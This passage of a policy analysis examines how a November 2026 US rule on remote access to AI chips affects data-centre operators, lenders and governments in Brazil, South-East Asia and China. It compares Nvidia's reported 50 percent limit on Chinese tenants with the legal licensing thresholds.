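It is also unclear why Brazil is on the list. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests that the most likely reason is a data centre under construction in the port of Pecém, apparently for ByteDance's TikTok. If TikTok used the chips there only to recommend videos, the data centre could qualify for the exclusion from the control on rentals, but the chip shipments would still need a licence under the five-country requirement.

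The exemption for American companies is the main complaint in both countries. Ramkishen Rajan, an economist at the National University of Singapore, points out in The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge* that two companies in the same building could face different rules. The Brazilian software association ABES, which represents about 2,000 companies, warns of unequal competition between Brazilian firms and American subsidiaries, according to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026). The public comments on the rule will probably include similar complaints, and a Brazilian cloud company with no Chinese customers has a good case.

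Indonesia and Thailand face similar choices to Malaysia, and Megaspeed has a company in each, but it is unclear what either government will do. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, wants South-East Asian countries to coordinate their response and deal with Washington together. This is difficult because each country could gain by being the first that BIS trusts.

### China's response

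China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" on 17 November and promised "necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted "on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry specified what measures China would take.

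Both accused Washington of departing from understandings between the two countries, which suggests that a response would most likely come through the trade truce. The truce expires on 10 January 2027, and Beijing could ask for relief from the November rule in exchange for another extension. M therefore risks cancelling S's contract in January and finding in March that it didn't need to.

### Nvidia's limit beside the legal tests

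Besides warning customers about the Remote Access Security Act, Nvidia has told them that it won't sell chips to companies that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report summarised in ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. Nvidia has reason to look strict, because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November amid the Megaspeed scandal, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has asked whether the company's culture encouraged illicit sales to raise revenue. The board has since set up a committee on national security and export controls.

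The private limit works differently from both legal tests. The table assumes that Nvidia counts all Chinese customers together across an operator's whole stock of chips, which is the natural reading of the reports.

| Operator and tenants | Nvidia's reported limit | More than 12 million TPP (744.24) | One company as primary user (744.23, on BIS's reading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M rents 1,000 of its 2,000 H100s to S | Sale allowed, at exactly 50% | Licence needed, at 15.8 million | Not met, at exactly 50% |
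| M rents 400 H100s to each of three unrelated Chinese companies | Sale refused, at 60% | Unclear: 6.3 million each, 19.0 million together | Not met, at 20% each |
| M rents 1,500 H100s to a Chinese shopping app, for recommendations only | Sale refused, at 75% | Excluded, if the supplier reports it | Probably met |
| Another operator rents all 600 H100s at one site to S, and 1,400 at an unlinked site to German firms | Sale allowed, at 30% | No licence needed, at 9.5 million | Met, at 100% of the site |

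An operator can still need a licence after satisfying Nvidia, and Nvidia may refuse an operator that does not need one. Nvidia's limit concerns Chinese companies, while the legal tests cover every company based in Macau or a D:5 country. Nvidia refuses the sale, whereas BIS could approve it.

Checking the private limit could also create legal duties for Nvidia. To apply a 50 percent cap, Nvidia has to ask M how many of its chips Chinese companies rent. If M answers that S rents 800 of its 2,000 chips, M is well within the cap. But Nvidia then knows that the data centre provides 12.7 million TPP to a restricted company, so it needs a licence to ship M anything more. If Nvidia ships without a licence because M meets the cap, M's answer is evidence that Nvidia broke the law.

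### Operators and lenders

The large operators expect little disruption. Singtel, the Singaporean telecoms company, told The Business Times that customers of its AI computing service are largely public bodies and research agencies and that the service re-exports no chips. Digital Realty, an American operator, expects minimal impact in the region but said it may have to be "even more selective" about tenants. These companies are likely to adapt easily because they have few Chinese AI customers to lose, but they also have an incentive to reassure investors.

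Equinix and the Malaysian company YTL make a different argument. Both provide colocation, supplying the building, power and cooling while tenants bring their own servers. Equinix said that it does not directly provide access to computing, and YTL said that the rule does not affect its colocation services. They may be right about the licence, since the tenant sells the computing time. But if every colocation provider takes this view, the checks depend on tenants like Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix had run Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL site. YTL called reports that its data centres had helped transfer chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue".

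Sources disagree about how much data-centre business depends on Chinese customers. Industry and government sources told The Straits Times that ByteDance leases about 90 percent of the computing capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state with most of the country's data centres. A source familiar with DayOne, a large operator there, said that TikTok accounted for less than 40 percent of its customer bookings and used ordinary processors, not AI chips. The same source said that four of DayOne's five largest customers were non-Asian, including Oracle. But Oracle has rented computing power in Johor to ByteDance, so capacity booked by non-Asian customers can still serve Chinese companies.

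Lenders have reacted more sharply than operators. A banker in Kuala Lumpur who finances data centres said his institution had put new deals on hold and that clarity might take three to six months. DayOne and the Australian company Firmus Grid have paused plans to list their shares, and AirTrunk has postponed a $1.5 billion fundraising in Singapore. The rule may have contributed to these delays, but the upheaval at Nvidia could also have made investors nervous.

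### Checking, restructuring or leaving

One prediction is that operators and host governments will adapt by checking customers and refusing restricted ones. The other is that the business will move to non-American chips, change its ownership structures or leave the market. The two predictions conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different parties. For example, M could refuse S, as the first predicts, and X could respond by renting through a company owned by its former managers, as the second predicts.

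The reaction to the AI Diffusion Rule is a weak guide to how companies would respond to a rule that was enforced. Companies protested, and BIS abandoned the rule before most of its requirements applied, so nobody had to refuse a customer or leave a market. Companies that waited did better than any that had spent money on compliance.

That experience, together with the suspension of the Affiliates Rule after six weeks, gives operators a reason to wait again. Waiting is riskier this time because the November rule took effect three days after BIS released it, and an operator that does nothing about an existing Chinese customer risks losing its supply of chips from February.

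The aftermath of the earlier chip controls is better evidence. National Law Review reports that demand for the most advanced chips fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, where companies built data centres to rent computing back to Chinese customers. When Chinese developers lost one legal route to Nvidia's chips, they found another. X still has several legal routes, including renting 757 H100s from each of several operators, renting in Virginia and using hosted models. All of these are easier than rebuilding its software around different chips.

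A large move to Chinese-made chips abroad therefore seems unlikely in 2027, especially while Chinese developers complain of shortages at home. JPMorgan calculates that Nvidia's share of future computing agreements with leading AI developers has fallen from more than 80 percent to 39 percent, according to NDTV Profit, as they turn to their own chips and to competing suppliers. But switching from Nvidia does not necessarily avoid US law, and M would need the same licences to buy AMD's MI325X. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* expect the rule to hurt American sales without stopping China's progress in AI, but the newspaper is state-run and the experts gave no figures.

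Some operators probably will leave. A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project told The Straits Times that up to half of the future capacity under contract in South-East Asia "may not happen", because operators had reserved about half of their electricity for Chinese clients. Lee Ting Han, who oversees investment in Johor's state government, expects delays but no widespread cancellations, though he has an interest in the projects going ahead and admitted that he didn't know how much capacity US-barred firms leased. Malaysia plans to charge data centres for contracted electricity even if they don't use it. An operator that lost its Chinese tenants would then have a strong reason to find new ones quickly, perhaps at lower prices, before it considered closing.

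Several things could help to separate the predictions in 2027:

| What to watch | Would favour checking and refusing | Would favour moving, restructuring or leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Existing Chinese contracts after 17 February | Operators get licences, or replace the tenants | Operators sell up or leave halls empty |
| Size of new rentals to restricted companies | Few rentals, of varied sizes | Many just under the limit, such as 757 H100s or 333 B200s |
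| New tenants | Operators reject companies that won't identify their owners | Recently formed companies take over the old tenants' contracts |
| Chips in new data centres | Mostly American, under licence | A growing share of Chinese-made chips |
| Malaysia's imports of AI chips | A dip, then recovery | Still low at the end of the year |

A fall in imports early in the year would mean little, since slow licensing could cause it. The shift to Chinese chips would be hard to see in Malaysia, because Johari has said operators will have to declare only chips covered by US export controls.

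Singtel is an early test of how quickly suppliers can get US licences. It has installed 4 of the 6 megawatts planned for its AI service and will probably need licences for the rest, which it intends to add from the first quarter of 2027. If a company with mostly public-sector customers and the government's help has to wait many months, smaller operators will see little reward for turning Chinese customers away.
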